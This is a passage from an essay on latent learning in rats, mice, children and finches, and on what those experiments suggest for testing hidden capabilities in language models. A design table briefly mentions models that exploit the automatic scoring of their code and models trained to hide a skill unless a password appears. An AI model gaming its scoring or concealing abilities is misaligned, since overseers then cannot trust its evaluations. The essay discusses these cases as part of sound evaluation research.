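Tolman and Gleitman's 1949 experiment avoids this problem. Their rats ran a T-shaped maze with food in a box at each end. On each of nine days, each rat chose a side on its first run, and the experimenters blocked that side on the second run so that it visited both boxes equally often. They then carried the boxes to another room, fed the rat in one and gave it an electric shock in the other. Two hours later they put the boxes back in the maze and let the rat run once. Of 25 rats, 22 turned away from the side with the shock box. If the rats had chosen at random, at least 22 would turn away from that side in fewer than one in ten thousand experiments.

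No turn in the maze had ever led to a shock, and both turns had led to food equally often, so neither habit should have been weaker. The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately: which box lay on which side, and what had happened in each box. An experiment by Seward in the same year counts against the alternative explanation that they saw or smelled the shock box from the junction and avoided it, though his result may not hold for other mazes. Rats that had explored his maze freely and then eaten in one of its two boxes could find their way to that box, but they did no better than chance if Seward had kept swapping the boxes between sides during the exploration. The swapping should not have mattered if the rats only needed to recognise the box from the junction.

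### Four designs and their results

Thistlethwaite's 1951 review sorted latent-learning experiments into four types. The counts below come from Croake, who used the same types in 1973 and listed the studies that had and had not found the effect, including a few published after the review.

| Type | Training and test | Found the effect | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Hungry rats run a maze without food, then find food at the end | 6 | 2 |
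| II | Rats explore an empty maze, then meet food or shock in one part of it | 9 | 2 |
| III | Sated rats run a maze that contains food or water, then run it hungry or thirsty | 6 | 2 |
| IV | Hungry or thirsty rats run a maze that also contains something they don't need at the time, and the experimenter then changes their need | 6 | 11 |

Most of the failures are in Type IV, the design of the failed Iowa study. The other three types together have 21 successes and 6 failures.

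The counts are only approximate. Croake lists a 1946 study by Karn and Porter as a success, but also reports that its differences, though in the expected direction, were not statistically significant. Tolman and Gleitman's experiment appears under Type II, though their rats found food on every training run. Haney's 1931 experiment is more typical of Type II. One group of rats explored a maze for 72 hours spread over four nights, while a control group spent those nights in a rectangular alley with no dead ends. When both groups then ran the maze for food, the explorers made half as many errors as the controls at first and continued to make fewer for the rest of the 18 days.

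Croake also looked for what the successful studies had in common. Rats did better when the goal boxes differed in feel as well as in colour, and when the maze had more landmarks. They did worse when something more interesting was nearby. In a study by Maltzman, for example, sated rats had to push past the food or water to reach a cage with a companion in it, and they later failed to find either when they needed it. In Type IV experiments, success was more likely if the rats had chosen their own way and been hungry rather than thirsty during training, and if they had gone through a period without the reward they wanted, as Walker's rats had.

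All of this is plausible, but Croake looks for faults mainly in the studies that failed. He says, for instance, that one of them used dry biscuit and only twelve rats. Such explanations need their own experiments, and Christie is one of the few who ran them. Christie first found that rats trained thirsty kept choosing the water side when they were hungry. In a second study, rats trained hungry could find the water when thirsty, but rats trained thirsty still could not find the food when hungry. Christie then gave new rats twenty exploratory runs before training, and both groups made the switch. Early exploration therefore helped, but we can't tell from these results whether it helped the rats learn about the food or use what they had learned.

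### The shortcut that few animals take

To argue that a rat's map is broad, which none of these experiments shows, Tolman relied on an experiment he published with Ritchie and Kalish in 1946. They trained 56 rats to cross a round table and follow a path with several right-angled bends to some food. They then blocked this path and added eighteen straight ones radiating from the table. One of these led almost directly to where the food had been, and 19 of the 53 rats that made a choice (36 per cent) ran to the end of it. Nine rats chose the next most popular path.

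In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) gathered the published attempts to repeat this. Including the original, they counted 13 studies and 47 experiments on rats, monkeys and people. Subjects preferred the shortcut in only 17 per cent of the experiments, preferred the paths next to the blocked one in 32 per cent, and had no preference in 26 per cent. The 17 per cent figure is probably too high, because they counted ties in favour of the shortcut and failed repetitions are less likely to be published. Goodman's 2021 review still cites the shortcut as evidence against the stimulus–response view.

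Nobody knows why the 1946 rats did so much better. The scoring helped a little, because a rat that chose one of the six paths leading away from the food got another try. Delmore argues that the rats simply headed for the lamp behind the food. Later experiments make that less likely. In one, the lamp and the food were together on one side of the table, and most of the rats ran the other way, along the paths next to the blocked one. In the experiments that Duvelle and Grieves reviewed, only people reliably headed for a light. The lamp may still have mattered in 1946, since Tolman and his colleagues never tested the rats with the lamp and the food in different places.

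Failing to take the shortcut doesn't show that an animal has no map, either. Wilson and Wilson tested people in a virtual version of the maze, then asked them to point to the goal. Groups that had mostly missed the shortcut pointed as accurately as the group that took it most often, and people drew fairly accurate plans of the maze whether or not they had found the shortcut. The rats may also have been too frightened by the strange test apparatus to use what they knew. In one experiment, more than half of them never made a final choice. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the sunburst maze is a poor test of cognitive maps, but they do not think this threatens the wider theory, which other behavioural evidence and brain recordings now support.

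### Mice in the dark

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) avoided the strange apparatus and the handling by leaving mice alone for a night. Each mouse could go back and forth between its cage and a dark labyrinth with six levels of forks and 64 dead ends. Ten mice were thirsty and could get a drop of water at one dead end. Nine others had water in their cages but none in the labyrinth.

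The thirsty mice learned the six correct turns from the entrance to the water after about ten drinks. At least five of them also improved suddenly. One mouse found the water after 75 seconds in the maze, and after 1,380 seconds it abruptly began to drink five times as often. At 2,070 seconds it suddenly began to take long, direct routes to the water from distant parts of the maze more often. These are records of single animals, not the group averages that Skinner distrusted.

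The mice also explored efficiently, reaching new dead ends much faster than an animal turning at random would. Rosenberg and colleagues simulated a mouse with no memory of where it had been, only four turning tendencies, such as going forward more often than back and alternating left and right turns. The simulated mouse was about 87 per cent as efficient as the real animals. Behaviour that looks as if it depends on a map can therefore come mostly from simple local rules.

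The mice that got no water in the labyrinth showed no sudden change. Rosenberg and colleagues note that, as Tolman argued, these animals may have had a detailed map but no reason to use it, and they left the question to future experiments. The mice were in the same position as Blodgett's unfed rats on day 6. To find out what they knew, someone would have had to make them thirsty and put water in the maze.

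### Latent learning with less than a map

An animal may be able to pass Blodgett's test without a map in Tolman's full sense. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, simulated an animal that learns, for each place and each move it could make there, how often it can expect to visit every other place soon afterwards. They define this expectation, the successor representation, as

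M(s, s′, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = s′) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

Here s is the present place, a is the move, and s′ is some other place. The term 1(…) equals 1 whenever the animal is at s′ and 0 otherwise, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later visits count for less. Separately, the animal learns how rewarding each place is, R(s′). The value of a move is then

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, s′, a) × R(s′)

with the sum taken over all places s′.

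An example with invented numbers illustrates how the simulated animal can learn without showing it. If γ is 0.9 and turning left at a junction brings the animal to the goal box on its third step, M for that turn is 0.9² = 0.81. Turning right leads into a blind alley and delays the animal, so M is only 0.4. While the box is empty, R is 0 and both turns have a value of 0, so the animal has no reason to prefer either. Once it finds food worth 5 in the box, the left turn is worth 4.05 and the right turn 2, and the animal begins to avoid the blind alley, although M has not changed.

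Menezes and colleagues ran simulated animals through a copy of Tolman and Honzik's 14-unit maze, with 50 unrewarded runs followed by 50 rewarded ones. Once the reward appeared, these animals learned to reach the goal faster than others that had no unrewarded runs. The same arithmetic seems to apply to the Iowa Y-maze and to Tolman and Gleitman's experiment, although Menezes and colleagues simulated neither. Hunger would raise R for the food side, a shock would make R negative for one box, and M would stay the same.

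M depends on how the animal moved while learning, so the way it explored should affect what it can do later. In the simulations, animals whose unrewarded runs had ended at the future goal learned faster afterwards than animals that had wandered for a fixed time from various starting points. Menezes and colleagues cite experiments in which rats showed a similar pattern. A rival simulation that learned which place follows which did not reproduce the difference.

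The successor representation has limits as an account of what rats know. It does not record which place comes next after each move, so an animal relying on it alone could not easily plan several routes and compare them. Menezes and colleagues also had to make their simulated animals rehearse staying at the goal, which is unusual, and without this step learning was slower and less stable, or failed. Still, their results show that although Tolman was right that rats can learn without showing it, such learning alone is not evidence for his other claim, that rats form a map.

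### Is a "hidden capability" a summary or a real thing?

An animal with a map and an animal with a successor representation might behave identically in Blodgett's maze. Someone who says that both "know the maze" may be summarising what they would do or making a claim about what is inside them. In 1948 the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl, who later failed to replicate Blodgett's result, proposed separate names for these two uses of terms for inner states.

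MacCorquodale and Meehl kept the name "intervening variable" for a term that only summarises relations between things an experimenter can observe. If "hunger" is shorthand for a formula that links hours without food to running speed, the term is correct if the formula predicts well, and there is nothing more to find out about it. A "hypothetical construct" names something that is supposed to exist inside the animal, though nobody has observed it. The predictions might all come true and the claim that it exists might still be false, because something else inside the animal might be producing the same behaviour.

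It was never clear which of these Tolman's map was. In 1954 MacCorquodale and Meehl granted that his experiments were a problem for the stimulus–response theorists. But, as Delmore reports, they thought his maps were metaphors that covered gaps in the theory.

MacCorquodale and Meehl were writing about animals, but we can apply the same distinction to language models. Suppose a model fails every test of finding security flaws in software, and someone says that "the model has a hidden capability". This could be a summary in the behaviourist's sense, a prediction that the model would succeed under conditions nobody has tried, such as a better prompt. It could also be a claim about a real inner state, meaning that the model's weights already contain something, perhaps a procedure for tracing how a program handles its input, that would produce success if nothing interfered.

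Either claim can be true without the other. If the better prompt contains most of the missing knowledge, the model may succeed even though its weights never contained the procedure. For Harding and Sharadin's imaginary model that never attempts hate speech, the summary is false, but the claim about its weights could still be true.

A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know whether the summary is true, because the harm depends on what users can get the model to do. But no tester can try every condition, and a well-supported claim about a real inner state gives a reason to expect success in untested conditions. More tests of the same kind are poor evidence for such a claim. Better evidence would be that the same procedure explains the model's behaviour on several quite different tasks, or that researchers can find that procedure by reading the model's internal states.

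### When the fault is in the test

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied a similar argument to machines, using the terms competence and performance, which cognitive scientists borrowed from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows or can do, whether or not its performance shows it. Firestone argued that researchers who compare people with machines often mistake a failure of performance for a lack of competence.

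One of Firestone's examples concerns programs that label images. Such programs sometimes give a confident label to a picture that looks like meaningless noise to a person. This doesn't establish that the programs see nothing as people do, because a person can call the picture "noise", while the program has to choose from a fixed list of objects. When people in experiments also had to choose from such a list, they picked the program's label more often than chance. Firestone recommended giving people and programs the same limits, or adapting the task to each, before concluding that one lacks an ability.

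The format of a test can greatly affect a model's score. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on a talk from late 2025. In the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. In late 2024 an early version of OpenAI's model o3 solved 87.5 per cent of one set, receiving the grids as rows of numbers that stood for colours. According to Mitchell, no model at the time of the talk did nearly as well when it received the same puzzles as pictures. A tester who used only the pictures would have greatly underestimated how well the models could solve the puzzles.

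Mitchell is more worried about the opposite error. Her group gave o3 and two other models a simpler set of these puzzles, again as numbers, and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the models' grids were correct, they stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. In the other cases, the rule was wrong or fitted the examples without using the idea that the puzzle was meant to test. A tester who sees a correct answer therefore still has to find out which ability produced it.

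Mitchell recommends that researchers look for other explanations of a result and test them with further experiments, as psychologists who study infants and animals have had to learn to do. A study published in 2007 found that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. Five years later, a different group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the pushing scenes, infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original author challenged that result, but in 2024 a replication by 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper.

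Anyone using Firestone's argument needs the same discipline, because someone determined to defend a model can blame the test for any failure, as Croake blamed dry food and small samples. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT-3 and some later models puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" The models did much worse when the puzzle came with an alphabet in an unfamiliar order, while people did about as well as before. Someone who thinks the models can reason by analogy might say that the new alphabet confused them. A tester can check this by asking a model which letter comes next in the new alphabet. If it answers correctly but still fails the puzzle, confusion about the order of the letters is not a good explanation for the failure.

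## Experimental designs that bring out silent learning

Behaviourists and cognitive psychologists disagreed about what the maze rats had learned, but both relied on behavioural evidence. Experimenters showed that unrewarded rats had learned something by changing the conditions and comparing how they then ran with how rats with a different history ran. They didn't need to examine the rats' brains, which is encouraging for people who test AI models from outside. But the experimenters knew what was probably keeping the learning silent, because they had withheld the food themselves. A tester who suspects that a model has a hidden ability usually has to guess what is hiding it.

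Psychologists have since found that learning can fail to show in behaviour for many reasons besides a lack of food, and they have designed experiments to address several of them.

### Offering an incentive at the test

In 1965 Albert Bandura showed 66 nursery-school children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable "Bobo doll". The adult was then rewarded in one version, punished in another, and neither in a third. Each child then played alone in a room with a Bobo doll and other toys. According to *Albert Bandura*, a UTEP teaching page, children who had seen the adult punished copied fewer of the attacks than the other two groups. Most of this difference came from the girls.

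Bandura then asked the children to show what the adult had done, and gave them stickers and juice for every act they reproduced. The three groups now did about equally well. The children who had seen the punishment had evidently learned the attacks too, but held back from performing them. Macmillan's *IMITATING THE ACTIONS OF OTHERS* notes that Bandura's explanation was similar to Tolman's explanation of latent learning.

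The treats can't have taught the children the attacks, because a child received one only after reproducing an act correctly. But Bandura began asking for the acts and rewarding them at the same time, so we can't tell how much the treats contributed. All three groups had also seen the attacks, and their films differed only in the ending. *On the origin of the reward function* describes a related study by Bandura and colleagues that included children who saw no film. These children were more aggressive towards the doll than those who had seen the adult punished, so a tester who only watched the children play might have concluded that the film had taught the punished-model group nothing.

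### Learning that needs a second lesson

Sometimes no incentive would be enough to reveal what an animal has learned, because the learning has no use until the animal learns something else. W. J. Brogden demonstrated this with dogs in 1939, in a procedure he called sensory preconditioning. He presented a bell and a light together 200 times, with no food or shock. He then followed one of them, say the bell, with a shock to the paw until the dog lifted its paw whenever the bell rang. Finally, he presented the light alone.

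The dogs lifted their paws to the light about ten times each on average, although it had never come before a shock. Control dogs, which had the same shock training but had never experienced the bell and light together, did so less than once on average. Their results rule out the possibility that the first group responded only because a dog afraid of a bell will react to any sudden signal. The first group must have learned during the 200 pairings that the bell and the light went together. Brogden could not have detected this learning by presenting the light before the shock training.

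In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested what rats had learned by changing the value of a food. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after eating the food they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free food. When the rats had the lever again, those made ill after eating the lever food pressed it less than the others. Both groups had pressed the lever for food and both had been ill, so to differ in this way, the rats must have learned which food the lever produced.

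The lever produced no food during this test. If it had, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing brought something they now disliked, and the experimenters could not have known when they learned it. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a similar precaution in an experiment on salt. Thirsty rats pressed a lever, one group for water and the other for a salty solution. The experimenters later deprived both groups of salt and let them press with neither liquid available. The rats that had worked for the salty solution pressed more, although the salt had been of no use to them during training.

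A negative result in the devaluation test is harder to interpret. In 1982 Adams reported that rats trained with 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less once the food had made them ill, but rats trained with 500 carried on pressing. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* also describes a study by Tricomi and colleagues in which people showed a similar change after long training. The usual explanation is that a habit has taken over, so the value of the outcome no longer affects the action. The 500-press rats may still have known what the lever produced. When Coutureau and Killcross temporarily switched off part of the frontal cortex in overtrained rats in 2003, the rats began to take the value of the food into account again, so they had kept knowledge that the standard behavioural test could not bring out.

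### Testing for a learned "no"

Animals can also learn that a signal means something will not happen. Suppose a tone usually comes before food, but no food follows when a light comes on with the tone. The animal stops salivating when the two come on together, and psychologists then call the light a conditioned inhibitor. If the experimenter presents the light alone, the animal does nothing, just as it would if it had learned nothing about the light.

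In a 1969 review, Robert Rescorla recommended two tests to tell these cases apart. In the summation test, the experimenter presents the light together with another signal for food, such as a buzzer, and checks whether the animal responds less than it does to the buzzer alone. In the retardation test, the experimenter follows the light with food and checks whether the animal learns this more slowly than it would with a new signal.

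Rescorla and Wagner's equation for blocking, ΔV = β(λ − ΣV), predicts both results. Training gives the tone a strength of 1 and pushes the light's strength towards −1, so that together they predict no food. If the buzzer also has a strength of 1, adding the light brings the total to 0. For the retardation test, suppose each pairing with food closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 1 (β = 0.2). A new signal starting at 0 passes 0.5 on the fourth pairing, while the light, starting at −1, passes it on the seventh.

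Either test could mislead if used alone. An animal that found the light unusually interesting might respond less to the buzzer because it was distracted, but it should learn quickly when food followed the light. An animal that had learned to ignore the light would be slow to connect it with food, but the light should not change its response to the buzzer. If the light passes both tests, neither explanation fits the results.

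In the retardation test, unlike the others, the animal learns during the test itself. Interpreting the result therefore requires comparing its learning with that of animals for which the light is new, or with its own learning about an equally noticeable signal it hasn't encountered before.

### When the chance of reward hides what an animal knows

Offering a reward brought out knowledge in the maze experiments, but rewards can also hide what an animal knows, as Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*. They trained thirsty mice to lick a tube for water after one tone and to hold back after another. Every day they took the tube away for 20 to 40 trials and recorded whether the mice still licked at the air.

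After 1,500 to 2,000 trials, the 14 mice seemed to have learned very little. With the tube in place, they licked after 96 per cent of the correct tones and 82 per cent of the wrong ones. When the tube was removed, they still licked after 93 per cent of the correct tones, but after only 19 per cent of the wrong ones. When it was put back, they licked after both again. The seven mice that Kuchibhotla and colleagues followed throughout training reached the expert standard after about 1,765 trials when tested without the tube, and after about 4,728 when tested with it.

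There was no separate group of untrained mice, but in the first 500 trials the mice could barely tell the tones apart even without the tube. They licked after 36 per cent of the correct tones and 25 per cent of the wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically reliable. So removing the tube doesn't produce good performance in a mouse that hasn't learned the task. The sight of the tube doesn't explain the effect, which also appeared in mice that pressed a lever, with the tube absent until they had earned water, and in rats that looked for food in a cup that was always there.

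Kuchibhotla and colleagues calculated that licking at everything brought in the most water early in training, so it may be a sensible policy for a mouse that is still learning. The ordinary measure, performance with the water tube present, also exaggerated the differences between mice. Mice took between 2,187 and 8,838 trials to become expert when tested with the tube, but only 1,348 to 2,332 without it. Ranking the mice by their rewarded performance would have made some look like slow learners when they were mainly slow to stop licking.

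Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues (2022), in *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, questioned whether this design uncovers hidden knowledge at all. Sixty people learned by trial and error to press a button for six made-up figures and not for six others, winning or losing money when they pressed. In some blocks they got no feedback. They seemed to do better in these blocks, as measured by d′, which compares correct responses with false alarms:

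d′ = z(correct responses) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of 0 means the person can't tell the two kinds of figure apart. In the blocks without feedback, d′ rose by 0.47. But people pressed less often for both kinds of figure, by about 8 percentage points for the correct ones and 15 for the wrong ones. In the best-fitting model, they had become more cautious but were using what they knew no better than before.

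A simplified version of the model shows how this can happen. The chance of pressing is 1/(1 + e^−(v + b)), where v is what the person has learned about the figure and b is a general readiness to press. If b is 0 and v is 3 for a correct figure and 0.5 for a wrong one, the person presses for 95 per cent of correct figures and 62 per cent of wrong ones. Lowering b by 1 reduces these to 88 and 38 per cent. False alarms fall much further than hits because the curve is steepest near 50 per cent, so d′ rises from about 1.4 to 1.5 although v hasn't changed.

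This explains the human result well, but it fits the mice less well. If greater caution alone had reduced their false alarms from 82 to 19 per cent, b would have had to fall by about 3. That would also have cut their licking after the correct tone from 96 to about 54 per cent, but it fell only to 93. This is a rough calculation from group averages, but Kuchibhotla and colleagues also found that a single shift in the threshold for licking could not reproduce the learning curves with and without the tube. In their best model, the learned values were the same in both situations, and only the weight given to the signals against licking changed.

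In *Rapid emergence of latent knowledge in the sensory cortex drives learning*, Drieu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) got better evidence by interfering with the learning itself. In eight mice, they used light to silence the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes sound, on 90 per cent of the rewarded trials. Eight control mice got the same light, but it had no effect on their brain cells. All the mice then had 20 unrewarded trials a day with the cortex working normally. In these trials, the mice whose cortex had been silenced during training were worse at telling the tones apart. If the absence of reward had only made mice more cautious, it should have done so in both groups, so the unrewarded trials must also have measured something the mice had learned, or failed to learn, during training.

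*Slow or sudden* points out that researchers routinely test conditioned fear without giving the shock, but rarely test reward learning without the reward. In the water maze, where a rat swims to a platform hidden below the surface, they often remove the platform and see where the rat searches. *Hippocampal development and the dissociation of cognitive-spatial mapping from motor performance* (Devan, Magalis and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier study in which this test reversed the impression given by training. Rats with damage to the caudate-putamen, a region deep in the brain, took a long time to escape during training because they kept close to the wall, but they searched in nearly the right place once the platform was gone. Rats with damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, escaped fairly well during training by using strategies such as circling at a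 constant distance from the wall, but showed no sign of knowing where the platform had been after it was removed.

A tester can also keep the reward the same and change the measure. *Visual statistical learning in children and young adults* reports on 45 people who watched pictures that always came in the same groups of three. When they later had to complete the groups, they did no better than chance. But when they had to spot a particular picture in a rapid series, they reacted in 429 milliseconds if it was the last of its group, compared with 467 for the first and 472 for the second. They had apparently learned the groups but couldn't use that knowledge deliberately. It is unclear why they reacted no faster to the second picture than to the first, since the first predicted it.

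### Blocking the output during training

In all these experiments the animals or people were physically able to show what they had learned. Charlesworth, Warren and Brainard (2012), in *Covert skill learning in a cortical-basal ganglia circuit*, made this impossible during learning. They studied adult Bengalese finches, which sing each syllable at a nearly constant pitch. A computer detected one syllable and played a burst of loud noise whenever its pitch fell on the wrong side of a threshold. A normal bird shifts its pitch within hours to avoid the noise. The shift depends on a circuit that influences song but isn't needed to produce it.

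Charlesworth and colleagues used a drug to block this circuit's signals to the area that controls the song, while leaving the circuit itself active. They trained the birds, then washed the drug out. The pitch of the target syllable changed as follows, counting shifts that avoided the noise as positive.

| Condition during training | Change by the end of training | Change after the drug had washed out |
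|---|---|---|
| No drug | 1.1% | — |
| Circuit active, its output blocked | 0.20% (not reliably different from zero) | 0.99% |
| Part of the circuit switched off | −0.19% (not reliably different from zero) | −0.07% (not reliably different from zero) |

While the output was blocked, the birds' singing showed no reliable sign of learning. Once the drug had cleared, they sang at the new pitch immediately, without further practice. Charlesworth and colleagues waited at least an hour for the drug to clear, but training had already ended, so the birds heard no noise during that time from which they could have learned the new pitch.

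The birds in the last row had the same kind of training with part of the circuit switched off, and they learned nothing. Blocking the circuit's output and switching part of it off each reduced the natural variation in pitch by just under a third, so the difference in learning is unlikely to be due to one group having less variation to learn from. The birds needed the circuit to be active to learn, even when it wasn't influencing their song, so it must have received detailed information about the song from other parts of the brain.

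### Three requirements

These designs suggest three requirements for showing that a subject has learned something silently. The tester must be able to change whatever is holding the behaviour back. The test must be too short, or provide too little information, to teach the behaviour. A comparison subject must take the same test without having had the experience.

If P is performance, the evidence for silent learning is the difference

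P(experienced, changed conditions) − P(inexperienced, changed conditions)

when the two subjects perform about equally under the usual conditions. A tester who changes the wrong thing will find no difference and may wrongly conclude that the subject has learned nothing. If the test itself teaches the behaviour, or there is no comparison subject, the mistake can go the other way, and the tester may credit earlier experience with something that the subject has only just picked up or would have done anyway.

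None of these experimenters was writing about language models, so the counterparts in the next table are analogies. They suggest changes a tester could make, but some may fail for reasons unrelated to why the original experiment worked.

| Design | What the experimenter changes | Possible counterpart for a language model | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive at the test | What the subject gains by performing | State in the prompt that a high or low score will have consequences | Yes |
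| Sensory preconditioning | Adds a second lesson that makes the first one useful | Fine-tune the model on two facts in separate texts, then ask a question that needs both | Yes, with invented facts |
| Outcome devaluation | The value of the outcome | State that a result rewarded in training no longer counts, and see whether the model still produces it | Partly, with models that exploit the automatic scoring of their code |
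| Tests for inhibition | Adds the suspected inhibitor to another task, then trains against it | Add a cue that may suppress a behaviour to a task the model normally does, then measure how quickly fine-tuning overcomes the cue | No known case of the two tests together |
| Unrewarded test trials | Removes the chance of reward | State that nobody will score the answers or use them in training | Yes, but the model may not treat the statement as true |
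| Blocked output | Removes a block that was present during training | Train the model with a removable component that suppresses the behaviour, then take the component out | Partly, with models that researchers trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password |

The songbird design is the hardest to transfer, because training normally changes a weight only if doing so would affect the error in the output. If a researcher multiplies a component's output by zero, changing the weights inside it can't affect the error, so the component can't learn in the way the finches' circuit did. The researcher would have to suppress the behaviour at a later stage while still letting the training signal reach the component. The password experiments are only a loose match, because in those the training itself creates the block.

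A language model's weights stay fixed during prompting, which makes it easier to test the model without teaching it the skill being tested. But the model can still learn from the prompt. If the prompt contains a worked solution, for instance, the model may succeed by following it. Fine-tuning also risks teaching the skill, because it changes the weights.

Views of outside testing diverge most over changing whatever holds the behaviour back. An optimist can point out that fairly simple changes, such as offering a treat or removing a tube, revealed a great deal of hidden learning, and that a tester can try thousands of changes on a model in a day. A pessimist can point to the mouse experiment, where the chance of reward hid what the animals knew. Few people had suspected this, because the chance of reward was a standard part of such experiments. A condition common to every test of a model could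 go unnoticed in the same way. Coutureau and Killcross's rats are a harder case still, because the change that revealed their knowledge was made inside the brain.

### Why a model seldom has an untrained twin

Brogden could take two similar groups of dogs and leave the bell–light pairings out of one group's training. To do the same with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), a developer would have to train a second model from scratch without the experience in question. That would cost about as much as training the first, which can run to hundreds of millions of dollars.

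Even with the money to train the twin, it would be hard to decide what to leave out of its training data. If a tester wants to know whether training taught a model to find security flaws, removing every text about hacking wouldn't be enough, because a model can also learn how programs fail from manuals, bug reports and ordinary code. If the developer removed those as well, the twin would be bad at programming in general and would fail the test for that reason alone. Philip Jensen raised much the same objection about control rats in the maze experiments.

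The models available as controls differ from the model being tested in too many ways. A model with random weights has had no training, but it can't read the question. A smaller model, or a copy that the developer saved halfway through training, is worse at almost everything, so its failure on a test is weak evidence about any one skill. Outside testers often have access only to the finished model.

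The problem is much smaller for the last stage of training, because a developer can keep a copy of the model from before fine-tuning and give both versions the same test. If only the later version flatters its users, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. Researchers have also trained pairs of small models from scratch, one with texts on a dangerous subject and one without. These pairs are properly matched, but the results may not hold for a model trained with a thousand times as much computing power.

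How much the missing twin matters depends on what the tester wants to claim. If a model writes a working attack on a computer system after a short prompt that contains no help, the developer already has a reason to worry, whatever part of training the skill came from. But when the model succeeds only after a long prompt or further training, the tester needs to compare it with a twin to work out how much it already knew.

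Developers can also compare test items instead of models, much as the picture experiment compared reaction times to different positions in a group. Before training, a developer can invent many random sequences and put half of them into the training text. If the finished model gives the included sequences much higher probabilities than the others, it has learned them, even if it never produces one in ordinary use. The omitted sequences provide the untrained comparison, so the developer doesn't need a second model. Researchers have used this method to measure how much models memorise. But it works only for material chosen and divided up before training, so it can't be used for an ability that nobody foresaw.

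## Whether neural networks learn things they do not show

Rats, mice and finches can learn things that their behaviour doesn't reveal until conditions change. Neural networks, including language models, may be different. Training changes a network's weights only to reduce its error on the training task, so information that never helps with that task might leave nothing the network could use later.

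Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that neural networks usually fail at latent learning, which is learning information that is irrelevant to the present task but useful for a later one. A network fails if it can't use the information when the later task arrives. Other researchers have found networks with abilities and facts that ordinary prompts do not bring out.

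### A fact learned in one direction

Suppose a network has met the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" in training. A tester can ask about it in either direction, with or without the sentence in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues predict these results:

| Question | Sentence in the prompt | No sentence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

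The network has learned that Plato taught Aristotle and can reverse the fact when the sentence stating it is in the prompt, but it can't answer the reversed question from memory. Training on the sentence raises the probability of "Aristotle" after "Plato taught". The error on that sentence doesn't depend on the probability of "Plato" after "Aristotle's teacher was", so training on it doesn't directly teach the reverse.

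Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on 20,000 invented facts about 1,000 invented things. The training data also included the reversed versions of all but 200 of these facts. The networks correctly answered forward questions about those 200 facts but scored close to zero on the reversed questions, despite having seen thousands of examples of reversal.

Another task used 4,096 codebooks, each replacing 40 symbols with others. The training text listed every codebook in full and gave examples of messages encoded with it. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the listing but never in a message. The trained network could recite these listings and encode new messages that used the other symbols. It could also encode the omitted symbols if the listing was in the prompt. Without the listing, it again scored close to zero on the omitted symbols.

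The third task was closer to Tolman's. An agent moved through a maze of small rooms, seeing only the 25 squares around it, and had to go to whichever of 20 objects the instructions named. In each maze, 15 objects served as targets during training and 5 never did, although the agent often passed them. One version learned by trial and error and another by imitating the best routes. Both did much worse with the 5 untrained targets than with the 15 trained ones, though they scored above zero because an agent can find an object by wandering. The trial-and-error agent was also trained to reconstruct what it saw, so it can't simply have ignored the objects. The sated rats at Iowa did better in the corresponding test, going to the food side once they were hungry.

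### What happens when the model gets a memory

Lampinen and colleagues then trained and tested networks with a retrieval system, which put relevant training episodes into the prompt, usually with some irrelevant ones. These networks did very well on the reversed facts and the omitted code symbols. In the mazes, they found the untrained targets more often than networks without retrieval did, but much less often than they found the trained ones. Retrieving only irrelevant episodes didn't help with the reversed facts.

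Testing a model before its developer has finished building products around it can miss abilities that those products later bring out. Suppose a tester asks a model to solve a problem by combining details from several technical documents that were in its training text, and it fails. Six months later, the developer connects the model to a search tool that puts the documents in the prompt, and the model solves the problem with its weights unchanged. The tester's result was accurate for the model alone, but not for the model with the search tool.

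The later success wouldn't show that the model had learned anything in training from those documents, since an otherwise identical model that wasn't trained on them might do just as well. The tester could have found the ability by pasting the documents into the prompt, but would have had to know which ones to paste. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem with a retrieval system that always supplied something relevant, which a real search tool may not do.

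How much retrieval helps also depends on how well the network can use what it retrieves. When Lampinen and colleagues left out training passages in which one part helped to predict another, retrieval raised scores on the hidden tests to only about 12 per cent for reversals and 6 per cent for codebooks. Large language models see plenty of such passages in ordinary text. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that models with more than about ten billion weights could work out unstated relations from a short prompt. Told that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, they could infer that Alice is Carol's grandmother, even when random letters replaced the names. The models mostly stored each stated link separately and combined the links only when a question required it.

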